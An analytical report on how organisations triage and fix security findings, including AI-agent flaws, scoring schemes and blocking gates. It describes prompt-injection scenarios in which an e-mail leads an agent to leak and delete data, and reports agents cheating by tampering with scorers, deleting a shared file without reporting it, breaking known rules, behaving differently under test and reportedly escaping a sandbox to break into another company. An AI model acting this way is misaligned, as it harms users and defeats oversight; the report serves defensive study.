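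The game made large tasks the better choice by design. In the running example, the best first fix is a one-day library update, so the same preference for small tasks would do no harm at the start, but it would matter later, when the team has to move from small fixes to the uncapped refunds. Engineers also can't see points next to each finding, so they could be more tempted to count finished tasks instead.

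Auditors are probably the closest of these groups to engineers, since they work through long checklists in which a few items need difficult judgment. Dierynck and Peters (2026) ran three experiments for *Auditor task prioritization*, with more than 350 professional auditors in all, according to Wisconsin School of Business' *The Bias That Makes Tough Audit Tasks Even Tougher* (2026). In the first two, the researchers set the task order, and auditors who started with an easy task generally performed worse than those who started with a difficult one. In the third, auditors chose the order. They tended to start with the easier tasks, especially under time pressure, and the researchers found no evidence that a sense of owning the project weakened this tendency.

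Peters suggests that easy tasks use up mental energy that hard ones need. If so, an engineer who clears three small findings before lunch may do worse on a difficult design problem that afternoon, but would presumably recover by the next morning. Time pressure in a security team can last for months, so its effect on which tasks people start with is more likely to persist.

None of these studies observed anyone fixing safety findings. Together, they make it likely that an overloaded team drifts towards easy work when its members pick their own tasks, even if its policy is severity-first. They don't reliably estimate how far it would drift, and the hospital and laboratory effects are too different in kind to average.

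### More findings from AI

The Verizon and Qualys figures mostly predate the surge in flaws that AI models find, so the load has probably grown since. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found with AI. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people responsible for the software. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed at the time of the count, a share that should rise as maintainers work through recent reports.

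A large company with paid staff can move faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* by Krebs on Security (October 2026). But each fix gives every customer a patch to test and install. One update can carry many fixes, though a larger update changes more things that could break. So when software makers fix flaws faster, the organisations in Verizon's data have more work to do.

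The quality of a report also affects how much work it creates. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had AI agents look for flaws in software that lets programs in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, use older C and C++ code. In repeated audits of one package, the agents filed 838 findings for $87, about ten cents each. A separate AI model judged the findings and rated only one false.

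Many of the reports were still hard to use. Some argued that a flaw existed without running a test to show it. Others combined several flaws or covered only part of one. The 838 findings reduced to 86 distinct defects, partly because the researchers audited the same code many times.

Momeu and Sen then gave some of the agents written triage rules. These agents had to decide whether each suspected flaw was real, file one report per root cause, attach the strongest evidence available and claim no more than the evidence supported. For both AI models tested, at most 51% of reports met these standards without the rules, and at least 74% did with them. The judge model scored the reports against the researchers' own rules, so these percentages do not show how many reports a maintainer would accept.

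Suppose a maintainer needs one hour to check a report that meets the rules and three hours for one that doesn't. If 51% of reports met the rules, checking a hundred would take 198 hours. At 74%, it would take 152 hours, or 23% less. Clearer reports would free some capacity for repairs. When the researchers used their improved agent on 19 widely used packages, it found 269 confirmed defects, and it found more in the Linux kernel. After rerunning the evidence themselves, they reported 78 findings to maintainers, who have fixed 24.

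### When a surge becomes a permanent backlog

Faghani models what happens when AI speeds up discovery but leaves capacity unchanged. Each system contains a pool of hidden flaws. New code adds to the pool, and discovery moves flaws from the pool to the backlog. The number of valid findings that arrive each week is

arrivals = share of findings worth acting on × AI speed-up × normal discovery rate × hidden flaws

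The backlog grows whenever findings arrive faster than the team can fix them. The largest speed-up in discovery the team can handle is the number of flaws it can fix each week divided by the number that would be found each week without AI. Suppose the customer-service company's software has 300 hidden flaws. Its testers find one in sixty each week, which is five, and new code introduces five new ones. If the team can fix ten a week, it can keep up with discovery up to twice as fast.

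Now suppose AI makes discovery six times as fast. Thirty findings arrive in the first week, and the backlog starts to grow by about twenty a week. But the pool shrinks as the AI finds old flaws, so arrivals fall. If all the findings are valid, the backlog peaks at about 120 around week 16 and clears after about a year. In the long run, nobody can find flaws faster than developers create them, so arrivals settle back to five a week, half of what the team can fix.

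However, the backlog never clears if developers create flaws faster than the team can fix them, such as twelve a week against the same capacity of ten. Faster discovery then only makes the backlog visible sooner. Faghani therefore distinguishes a temporary shock, in which fixing flaws in a poor order only delays some fixes, from a lasting overload, in which it leaves some flaws open for good.

For the sorting of findings, the model defines triage load as arrivals divided by the number of findings the team can check, and sets

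triage quality = 1 / (1 + γ × (load − 1)) when load is above 1

Quality is 1 when the load is 1 or less, and the constant γ determines how much overload lowers it. If thirty findings arrive in a week and the team can check twenty, the load is 1.5. With γ at 2, quality falls to 0.5. The model divides exposure by quality, so the same open flaws now count as twice as dangerous. In the example, arrivals drop below twenty after about five weeks and quality returns to 1, well before the backlog peaks.

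Exposure also depends on how long a flaw stays open after attackers have a working method. If a fix takes 40 days and attackers need 30 to develop a method, they can exploit the flaw for 10 days. If AI halves their development time to 15 days, they can exploit it for 25.

The formula for quality is a guess. The simulation can show when a team falls behind, but it cannot compare effort-first with severity-first triage, because it never puts findings in an order and every fix uses the same amount of capacity.

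Faghani simulated a company with 260 connected systems, including a few hubs with many connections, where flaws were discovered at eight times the normal speed. One remedy doubled repair capacity. Another, segmentation, weakened the connections between systems by 60%, making it harder for an attacker who broke into one to reach the next. Both results below are averages over 32 runs, and the risk score gives more weight to critical systems.

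| Remedy | Average backlog per system | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Double the repair capacity | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Weaken connections by 60% | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.62 |

The paper argues that segmentation can reduce risk more than faster repair in networks with hubs. These results suggest the opposite, since doubling capacity led to a lower risk score than segmentation did, and adding segmentation to the doubled capacity helped only a little. But the two changes differ in size and cost, so a company can't use the table to decide which to buy.

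All the inputs are synthetic, and Faghani presents the results as a check on how the model behaves, not as an estimate of risk at a real company. The condition for a growing backlog is more useful because a company can test it with its own records. It needs to count the valid findings that arrive and the fixes it completes each week, and to separate old flaws that a new tool has just uncovered from flaws in recently written code. If flaws in recent code alone arrive faster than the company can fix them, the backlog will keep growing after the surge of old flaws has passed.

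## How do findings about AI agents differ from ordinary software flaws?

The flaw in the running example's vulnerable library (E) is either present or absent, and installing a new version removes it. Most of the evidence on patching concerns flaws like that. But the e-mail carrying the prompt injection (B) may work on the agent one day and fail the next, and no supplier offers a version that ends the problem. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

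### Failures that happen in only some runs

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a news report on the results.

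| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All six models cheat, so recording only that the agent "can cheat" would give a team nothing to rank by. For a failure like this, the harm rate has three parts:

harm rate = harm per failure × share of runs that fail × runs per day

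An agent that fails in 0.8% of runs fails eight times a day if it handles 1,000 tasks a day, and about once every twelve days if it handles ten a day. A company would have to measure its own rate, because its tasks will differ from Gray Swan's scenarios.

It is also harder to tell when a finding is fixed if the agent fails only some of the time. Suppose a team rewrites the agent's instructions and runs the failing case fifty times without a failure. If the true failure rate is still 2%, the agent will pass such a test 36% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 runs without a failure, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. The effort estimate should include setting up those runs and checking the results.

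A test may find no problem even when one exists. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous behaviour can go undetected before release. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

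An attacker can also try again. In the running example, suppose an injected e-mail succeeds 5% of the time. If one malicious e-mail arrives every fifty days, the daily chance of a leak is one in a thousand. But if an attacker sends fifty e-mails, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. Halving the success rate to 2.5% halves the risk from the occasional e-mail, but reduces the risk from the persistent attacker only from 92% to 72%.

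Real attempts are not independent. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of AI models, and 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt independently had that chance, a person who made a hundred would succeed at least once 94% of the time. The 4,508 participants averaged more than a thousand attempts each, yet only 1,179 (26%) ever succeeded. Either a few people made most of the attempts, or success depends heavily on skill. A team therefore can't use an average success rate to estimate the likelihood of a successful attack without some idea of who would attack its agent and how often.

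### Severity depends on what the agent can reach

The same trick on the same model may produce just bad text in a chatbot that can only write text, but a data leak in an agent that can read customer records and send e-mail.

Microsoft's rules for rating AI vulnerabilities reflect this. Microsoft (2023) introduced them to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to discuss the impact of a report. Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to Important. If the attacker can only influence the text the model produces, Microsoft treats the report as a content issue and assesses it separately.

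OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, gives a similar example for its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). A flaw that lets an attacker query a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and e-mail them to a competitor.

An agent finding can therefore become more severe without any change to the flaw. Suppose the company had audited its agent before connecting the refund tool. A trick that made the agent misread order numbers would have been a nuisance then, but could cost the company money now. The team would need to rate the finding again whenever the agent gains a tool or permission, so it has to keep a record of minor findings it chose not to fix.

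Conversely, taking away a tool can make a finding less severe without fixing its cause. OWASP advises this when most of a finding's score comes from the agent's capabilities, because in its view fixing the technical flaw alone would barely reduce the risk.

### Why prompt injection resists patching

Databases once had a similar problem. Programs pasted users' text into database commands, so an attacker could type a command where the program expected a name. Developers largely solved this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text, whatever it contains.

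Language models have no equivalent separation. The agent's model receives the company's instructions and the customer's e-mail as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where the e-mail begins and train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but the model learns this only as a tendency. Training can make injections succeed less often, but it doesn't give the guarantee that a database does, and an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version works.

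The agent's job makes the separation harder still, because the company wants it to act on some text from outsiders, such as "Please refund order 512." An e-mail that says "Please send me the other customers' addresses" is also a polite request. The two differ in what the sender has a right to ask for, so the agent needs to know who the sender is and what that person may see, which a filter for suspicious wording can't provide.

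In one OWASP scenario, someone asks a support agent for a summary of all known issues with a software release. The request contains no hidden command, but the agent takes "issues" in its broadest sense, searches the company's internal engineering database, which it has permission to use, and hands over a list of unpatched security flaws. In another scenario, an injected e-mail makes an agent search an inbox for sensitive information, send it to the attacker and delete the original message. Monitoring software may record only an agent using its normal tools.

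A more suspicious agent will also turn away some customers with genuine requests. Refusing legitimate requests is one of the twelve risk categories in *CART*, the automated testing system, so a crude fix for B could produce a new finding.

These difficulties explain why the example allows half a day for rewording an instruction and thirty days for B. Rewording may lower the success rate, but to remove the cause, the company has to redesign the agent so that text in an e-mail cannot give the agent access to data the sender has no right to see.

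### Findings that reopen when the model changes

A fix to ordinary code usually lasts until somebody changes the code, but a fix that relies on a model's behaviour can fail when the supplier replaces the model, even if nothing else changes.

The change could be large. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although both come from the same developer and the same generation. A company that tested its instructions on Neon and then switched to Hydrogen might see an old problem return. But this compares two different models on standard tasks, so it doesn't measure how often an update reopens a finding that a team has closed.

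An update can also make a failure more severe without making it more frequent. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, UK AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more harmful, even if the cheating rate stays constant. The same article describes two models that recognised the rules of a test and broke them. One raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, and the other made exceptions for itself. A clearer instruction may therefore do little to prevent violations if the agent already understands the rule.

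Retesting after each update adds effort that a one-time estimate leaves out. Releases come quickly. Gray Swan, for example, published reports on three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November 2026. If the supplier in the running example changed its model once a month and each retest of the unclear wording (D) took half a day, the retests would take six days a year, twelve times as long as the original fix. Automated tests would reduce this work, and a refund limit in the payment code would avoid most of it, because the limit works the same way whichever model is in use.

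Model updates can also lower a finding's harm rate without any work from the team, because a new model may resist an attack that worked on the old one. A team that expects this may be tempted to wait for an update, although the supplier has usually promised nothing about that particular finding.

### Harm without an attacker

CVSS, which rates the technical severity of software flaws, describes how an attacker reaches a flaw and what the attack does. Many agent failures happen without an attacker. In a Gray Swan scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

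A far more serious case happened outside the tests. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack the company.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints from users about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labeled 43% of the 3,607 reports as involving overeagerness, meaning roughly that the agent did more than the user wanted, and 17% as involving destructive actions. A report can have several labels. The classifier also rated 79% of the reports as negligible or minor harm and 3.4% (121 reports) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical.

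Nobody verified these reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about a slightly excessive edit, so the percentages don't show how common each problem is. The reports do show that users see a wide range of harm even when no attacker is involved. EPSS and KEV, the public sources on exploited flaws, don't cover such failures. Their likelihood depends on how often the agent does the risky task, which the company can count in its own logs. That may make these failures easier to rank than B, where the company has to guess how many people will attack.

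### What companies fix after a penetration test

The most direct data on which AI findings get fixed still come from the penetration tests in Cobalt's 2026 report. In those tests, 32% of AI findings were rated high risk, and 38% of those were fixed.

A year earlier, Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025) gave a figure of 21%. The apparent improvement is hard to interpret because the two announcements define their numbers differently.

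| | 2025 announcement | 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share fixed in AI applications | 21% | 38% |
| Findings that this share covers | All flaws in the headline, perhaps only serious ones in the text | High-risk findings |
| Meaning of the "32%" in both years | Tests that found a serious flaw | Findings rated high risk |
| Serious findings fixed across all applications | 69% | 86% at the typical organisation |

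If the 21% covers all flaws, part of the rise comes from a change of definition. Across all applications in the 2025 data, customers fixed 69% of serious findings but only 48% of all findings. If AI findings followed the same pattern, a 21% fix rate for all flaws would correspond to about 30% for serious ones, and the real improvement would be from 30% to 38%. If the 21% covers only serious flaws, the fix rate rose by the full 17 points.

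The periods covered by the two editions may also overlap. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), a marketing page for the newer report, describes five years of data. If each edition pools several years, the change between editions will understate any recent improvement. According to the page, two serious AI vulnerabilities also stay open for every one that customers fix, but at a 38% fix rate the number is closer to 1.6.

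Cobalt has a commercial interest in these figures, because it sells the tests that find such flaws and recommends continuous testing as the remedy. The Cyentia Institute analysed the data independently, which gives some protection against arithmetic errors, but the sample is still biased because all the data come from companies that chose to buy tests from Cobalt. Continuous testing also seems a slightly odd remedy for customers who leave most of their high-risk AI findings open, since it would add more findings to their backlog.

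Cobalt's technology chief points to flaws inside the models, which is a plausible explanation for prompt injection. It fits less well with the findings that Zhang and colleagues and Maiti describe, such as a tool that runs any code it receives or a readable file of credentials, because the company that runs the agent controls those. Customers can act even when the flaw is inside a model, and the technology chief advises them to block vulnerable models' access to data.

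High effort or unclear ownership could produce the same low rate. For example, the security team may think the problem belongs to the people who wrote the agent's instructions, while those people think it belongs to the model's supplier. Cobalt's survey hints at confusion inside companies, since 57% of senior executives believe their organisation consistently meets its deadlines for fixes but only 15% of security practitioners agree. That result covers all kinds of software, so it doesn't explain why AI applications do worse.

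The lower share of AI findings fixed may simply reflect their age. Many companies have only recently started testing AI applications, so their AI findings may be newer on average. Companies would then have had less time to fix them, and would have fixed a smaller share even if they worked at the same speed.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know the date of each finding, its estimated effort, its named owner (if it has one) and whether the cause lies in the model, the instructions, the permissions or ordinary code. They could then compare fix rates for AI and other findings the same number of days after discovery. If effort explains the gap, findings that need equal work should have similar fix rates in both groups. If dependence on suppliers explains it, the gap should mostly disappear for flaws in code and settings that the customer controls. If ownership matters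 most, AI findings with a named owner should be fixed nearly as often as findings in other software.

The records should also include how each finding was closed. A company that takes a tool away from its agent reduces the harm but doesn't repair the model, and Cobalt doesn't specify in its announcements whether that counts as fixed. Until someone publishes such data, the 38% is good evidence that serious AI findings often stay open among Cobalt's customers, but it can't show that the customers left them open because they preferred easier work.

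### Scoring schemes for agents

Several groups have proposed ways to rate agent findings. They differ in what they count, and none of them ranks findings by effort.

| Scheme | Main inputs | Result | Covers harm without an attacker | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Type of attack, its impact, whether a user must act | Critical to Low | No | No |
| OWASP | CVSS score, ten features of the agent, known attacks, mitigations | 0 to 10 | Only if the team can give the failure a CVSS score | No |
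| CART | Severity, blast radius, reproducibility, confidence | P0 to P3 | Yes | No |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Severity, probability, exposure | L1 to L4 for severity | Yes | After ranking |

The table's last scheme comes from safety engineering, where analysts list the ways a system can fail and rate the effects of each. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to the output of software that monitors agents. A failure at L1 halts automated processing, one at L2 needs a person's review before anyone relies on the result, and failures at lower levels get sampled or handled automatically. The team considers feasibility only after ranking a failure, when it chooses a response.

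Boston and colleagues tested the severity part, without probability or exposure, on an agent that checks made-up audit documents. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the rules sent 243 of them (about 2%) to a person. All but 23 of those came from a quirk of the simulation, in which hidden system files inflated the count of expected documents.

The test also exposed a weakness in rating findings one at a time. A single defect, in which the agent treated every document as an invoice, produced 10,057 findings. Each was rated L3, so all went to automated tracking. But the monitors' results looked the same with and without the 100 errors that the researchers had planted, partly because this defect hid them. Boston and colleagues conclude that such defects should be fixed first, yet their routing rules would not have sent this one to a person. Grouping the findings by cause before rating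 them would have made the defect's importance easier to see.

Scoring B under the OWASP and CART schemes shows how differently they treat an attack that works only some of the time. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current OWASP version to March 2026. OWASP starts from a CVSS score and adds part of the distance to 10:

score = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × features ÷ 10 × threat) × mitigation

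The features are ten properties of the agent, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose B has a CVSS score of 8.7. The agent might get 1 each for acting without approval, taking orders in natural language and behaving unpredictably, and 0.5 each for its tools, its use of context, its opacity and its memory, for a total of 5. The threat value is 0.97 when a working attack exists, and mitigation is 1 when there is no effective protection. The score is

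8.7 + 1.3 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 9.3, which is Critical

*CART* adds up four ratings. Severity, blast radius and reproducibility run from 1 to 5, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose B gets 5 for severity, 4 for blast radius, 2 for reproducibility because the attack usually fails, and 0.9 for confidence. With the weights from the paper's experiments, the score is

0.35 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.20 × 5 × 0.9 = 4.05

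P0, the top priority, starts at 4.2, so B is only P1. If the attack worked every time, reproducibility would rise to 5 and the score to 4.65, which is P0. But the OWASP score would fall from 9.3 to 9.2, because a fully predictable agent loses the point for unpredictability.

Both treatments have some logic. CART gives less weight to a failure that rarely recurs, which suits accidents but gives too little weight to an attack that someone can easily retry with fifty e-mails. OWASP treats unpredictability as a danger in itself. Microsoft's classification has no separate input for the success rate, although its engineers also consider how easy an attack is. It would presumably rate B as Critical because the agent reads the e-mail without anyone clicking.

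CART also adds its ratings instead of multiplying them, so a trivial problem can score highly. The missing log field (C) might get 1 for severity but the maximum for everything else, because it affects every conversation and nobody doubts it. It would then score 3.6 and be ranked P1, the same as B. A harm rate, which multiplies severity by likelihood, would keep their scores far apart.

OWASP's formula raises scores and narrows their range. If every finding in the example's agent gets the same 5 points for features, and the team leaves the other settings alone, the formula reduces to 4.85 + 0.515 × CVSS. No finding can then be rated Low, and the findings rank in the same order as their CVSS scores. That order can change only if the features, threats or mitigations differ between findings. With 9 points for features, as in one of OWASP's own examples, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 scores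 9.0, which is Critical.

Under the formula, limiting an agent that has a severe flaw also lowers the score only slightly. If a person had to approve every action and the agent could only read data, B's feature total would drop from 5 to 3.5 and its score from 9.3 to 9.1, unless the team also lowered the CVSS score. Strong, tested mitigations multiply the score by 0.67, which lowers B's to 6.3, or Medium. OWASP describes that multiplier as provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their mitigations work.

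As with CVSS scores, a team can't use any of these scores as a harm rate in the ratio rule. OWASP warns that the difference between two of its scores has no fixed meaning and tells users to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equally urgent.

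## Do blocking gates get more fixed than advisory ones?

Whether a finding gets fixed depends largely on whether someone who tries to proceed without fixing it is blocked, warned or neither. A severity score alone doesn't force anyone to fix it. A lot of the research on this comes from hospitals, where the software doctors use to order drugs and tests can warn them about an order or block it.

### From a report to a hard stop

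Researchers at Yale reviewed studies of such alerts in 2018. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, a trade-press summary of the review, describes three kinds. A passive alert shows information without interrupting the user. A soft stop lets the user continue after entering a reason. A hard stop either prevents the action or requires a third party to override it. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's medical centre, adds a "nearly hard stop", which users can override themselves, though doing so is deliberately inconvenient.

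| Gate | What the user meets | Who can let the action proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Passive report | Information that nobody has to read | The user |
| Warning in the workflow | A message while the user is doing the work | The user |
| Soft stop | A request for a reason | The user, after answering |
| Nearly hard stop | A refusal, with an awkward way around it | The user, with some trouble |
| Hard stop | A refusal | A third party, or nobody |

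A hard stop is a blocking gate. A nearly hard stop is similar, but users can grant their own waivers. The other three gates are advisory.

Researchers don't use labels such as "soft stop" consistently. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement. *What behaviour change techniques have been used to improve adherence* reviews attempts to reduce unnecessary scans for back pain, in which a soft stop required extra details from the doctor, a medium stop required a conversation with a colleague, and a hard stop required a consultant's signature or warning signs in the patient. A result about soft stops in one study may therefore have little bearing on the soft stops in another.

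### Bug reports at Facebook

Facebook got very different results from two ways of using Infer, a program that looks for errors in code without running it (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019, *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*). At first, Infer checked the company's whole Android codebase every night and produced a list of issues. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of these issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms.

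The team then had Infer comment on each code change during review, before the change was merged. Developers fixed more than 70% of the issues it raised. They explained that acting on a report from the nightly list meant dropping one problem and recalling another, while a review comment concerned code they were already discussing. The nightly list also often reached the wrong person, since whoever wrote the faulty code might have left the company.

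Infer was most likely advisory both times, so the case shows the value of timing rather than blocking. The article never states whether a change could go ahead with an Infer comment unresolved, but developers left almost 30% of the issues unfixed. They also left unfixed about half of the issues from a later check, which looked for errors between parts of a program that run at the same time. If the comments had been blocking, each unfixed issue would have needed a waiver, and the article mentions none.

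Even as evidence about timing, the comparison is rough. The nightly run covered old code, while the comments normally covered only issues that the change had introduced. Those newer issues may have been easier to fix, since a developer can probably fix a mistake made that morning faster than one a colleague made three years ago. The near-zero rate is also based on no more than 30 issues.

Facebook did block some changes with a second tool, Zoncolan, which looks for security and privacy flaws. Distefano and colleagues write that the security engineer on call checks an alarm, blocks the change if necessary and helps its author write it safely. When a category of alarm is very reliable, Zoncolan comments on the change directly, without the engineer. In six months, Facebook used Zoncolan to catch 211 severe flaws during review and 122 in existing code, and close to 80% of the tool's reports led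 to action. Facebook didn't run Zoncolan without the blocks for comparison, so it's unclear how much the blocks contributed to these results.

### Hard stops in hospitals

The Yale review covered 32 articles. According to TechTarget, 79% or 88% of the studies found that hard stops brought an improvement, depending on the kind of measure. The rates were lower in the review's more detailed breakdown, where 11 of 15 studies of care delivery found an improvement, but only half of the studies of patients' health did.

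Only four of the studies compared hard stops with soft ones. Hard stops did better in three, including one where they saved more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth, which tested reminders to renew orders for restraining a patient, both kinds of alert worked better than none, but neither worked better than the other. No study compared how often patients were harmed with each kind.

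Advisory alerts also change what doctors do. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies and found that 58 reported better prescribing, including all four that tested passive alerts. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government's health research agency, found moderate evidence that alerts reduce medication errors, but only weak evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs. Researchers usually measured the benefits and the harms in separate studies, so the review could not estimate the net effect.

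Doctors immediately dismiss up to 95% of alerts, according to TechTarget, but a high override rate can make an alert look less useful than it is. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode most of them and left most of the orders they started from an alert unsigned. Yet in an earlier comparison, doctors who received the alerts placed the recommended orders more often than those who did not. A team that measures an advisory gate only by how often people click past it could also underestimate its effect.

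### A trial that ended early

The clearest comparison comes from a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in 2006 and 2007. The blood thinner warfarin and a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient takes both. Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In the first group, a nearly hard stop blocked orders for either drug if the patient was already taking the other. The second group had the hospitals' usual safeguard, a warning from a pharmacist.

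The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the first group, which had the block, and 20 of 148 (14%) in the second. The block was about four times as effective by this measure, though clinicians still got past it 43% of the time.

After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients in the first group had waited for a drug they needed. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that denying it to the second group would be unethical.

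At the second group's rate, the 194 alerts would have stopped about 26 orders, so the block stopped about 85 more. One treatment was delayed for roughly every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether the benefit outweighs the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the trial did not measure.

The harm came from blocking a drug that some patients needed immediately. A company that blocks a new version of its agent can usually keep running the old one, so wrongly blocking a release often does less damage, though the damage is greater when the new version contains an urgent fix.

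### What a block does to a repair queue

A doctor can often satisfy a drug alert in seconds by choosing a different drug, but an engineer may need thirty days to satisfy a gate that blocks on the prompt injection (B). The hospital studies therefore show that blocks change decisions, but are much weaker evidence that blocks get long repairs done. A gate also adds no engineering time, so getting one finding fixed sooner delays others unless the company responds by assigning more people.

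Blocking is easy to justify for a first launch because nobody uses the agent yet. B does no harm while the gate is closed, though the company loses time and revenue.

The calculation changes if the agent is already live with all six findings. Suppose a gate stops every new release until B is fixed, and the team works in the order the ratio rule gives. The team finishes the library, the rate limit, the refund cap and the clearer wording by day 11.5, but none of these fixes can reach customers until B is fixed on day 41.5. Total harm rises from 3,019 points to about 5,354. The gate doesn't protect customers from B during that time, because the version they are using already has it.

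The team could avoid this by letting through releases that only fix things, or by blocking only changes that make the agent more dangerous. Infer's comments normally worked the second way, covering only new issues. But a gate that checks only new issues puts no pressure on anyone to fix B. To get B fixed, the company has to give someone a deadline or take away the live agent's access until the work is done.

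### How gates weaken

Gates become less effective when they stop too many people unnecessarily. *Impact of a “Chart Closure” Hard Stop Alert on Prescribing* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with diabetes. In the pilot, the researchers judged 107 of 284 alerts (38%) unnecessary or inappropriate. After the full launch, the alert did not appear in about 28% of the visits that seemed to call for it, largely because even this hard stop could be dismissed, and an earlier dismissal had kept it from appearing again.

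Some false alarms come from poor design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that tells doctors to check a new patient's medicines. The alert also interrupts doctors who open the medicine list before the pharmacist has finished with it. The list really is incomplete at that point, but the doctor isn't the person who needs to act.

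Gates for AI agents face a further problem because the agents fail only some of the time. Suppose the company wants a failure rate below 1% and requires 300 test runs without a failure. An agent with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, would still fail this test about 26% of the time. Engineers would soon learn that a failed test may just be bad luck and be inclined to rerun it. But an agent with a true rate of 1% passes about 5% of the time, and if the team allows itself ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%, even though the written requirement hasn't changed.

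People also find ways around gates they dislike. Of the ten studies in the Yale review that reported users' experience, three found poor acceptance. In one, doctors avoided a note template because it contained a hard stop. In another, the researchers suspected that staff entered false values to stay below the alert threshold. In a third, many doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this left contradictory records. Hospitals with better acceptance had involved users in the design and responded quickly to complaints. In one study, researchers attributed the better acceptance to how rarely hard stops occurred.

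If a gate blocks any finding with a score of 7 or more, an engineer can similarly avoid it by rating the finding 6.9. This may not be dishonest, since two competent scorers can easily differ by a point, as they did for the vulnerability whose CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 within a month. When a release depends on the score, a team will tend to find the lower one more convincing. The company can reduce this pressure by having someone outside the team set the rating and by recording every change to it. If it does neither, the gate may fail to stop releases and also make the company's severity data less accurate.

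### The Challenger waivers

A gate can also remain officially in force while the people in charge waive it every time. NASA did this before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's two booster rockets to keep hot gas from escaping. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and the contractor, Thiokol, came to accept O-ring damage that neither had originally expected.

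In December 1982, NASA's Marshall centre reclassified the joint from Criticality 1R, meaning it had a working backup, to Criticality 1, meaning a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so the programme needed a waiver. An official signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other NASA officials, Arnold Aldrich and Richard Kohrs, told the Commission in interviews that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied any connection. Several documents still listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

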